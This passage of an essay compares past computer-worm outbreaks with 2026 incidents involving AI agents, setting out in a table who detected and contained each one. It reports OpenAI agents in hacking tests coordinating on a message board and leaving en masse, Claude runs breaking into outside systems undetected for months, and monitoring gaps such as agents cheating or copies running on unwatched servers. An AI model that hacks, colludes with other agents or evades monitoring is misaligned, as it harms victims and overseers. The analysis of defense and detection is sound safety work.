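This weakens one hope for AI defenders, that they could share what they learn almost instantly. A monitor can warn a million computers in seconds, but the warning does little good on a machine whose owner has not repaired the flaw. AI could also speed up repairs, especially if software companies let it write and install them without waiting for a person, but a faulty repair would then spread just as fast.

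### Who did the work?

| Case | Who noticed | How long it took | Who stopped it | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Administrators | Hours | University programmers | Distributed |
| Blaster, 2003 | Computer owners | Hours | Microsoft, internet providers and owners | Mostly central |
| Welchia, 2003 | Network administrators | About a day | Administrators, and its own expiry date | Mostly distributed |
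| Conficker, 2008 | Security companies | Days, then about 12 weeks to announce a coalition | Working group and registries | Central tool, shared control |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 2 days, then 9 | Both companies, after an unexplained mass exit | Central |
| Claude incidents, 2026 | Anthropic | About 3 to 7 months | Mostly nobody, as the runs ended | None in most cases |
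| Malicious PyPI package, 2026 | PyPI's security systems | About an hour | The same systems | Central |
| Moltbook flaw, 2026 | Outside researchers | About 3 days | The site's operators | Central |

Rival AI systems did not hold a rogue one in check in any of these cases, although the ecological analogy predicts that they would. AI helped with defense by sorting Hugging Face's alerts, reconstructing the attack and reading 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, but people set up these systems and decided what to do with the results. PyPI's scanners came closer to an immune system because they removed the package automatically, but they guard a single software repository with a central operator. Welchia was the only defender that spread by itself, and it caused a second emergency.

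This list leaves out successes that nobody noticed. If a monitor blocks an agent's first suspicious step, or an agent decides not to cheat, there is usually no incident to investigate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the hacking tests, and only about 1,200 used the main message board. Most of the others may never have found the board, but some may have ignored it. OpenAI chose the transcripts that METR studied mainly by searching for agents that had used the board, so agents that misbehaved in another way, or behaved well throughout, would usually be missing.

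Failures that nobody noticed are also missing from the record. The two victims that Anthropic reached learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic told them, and its first search missed the January incident. Anthropic's review of 481 million transcripts comes closest to a complete count, but it covers only activity that Anthropic recorded, so it would miss a copy running on someone else's server.
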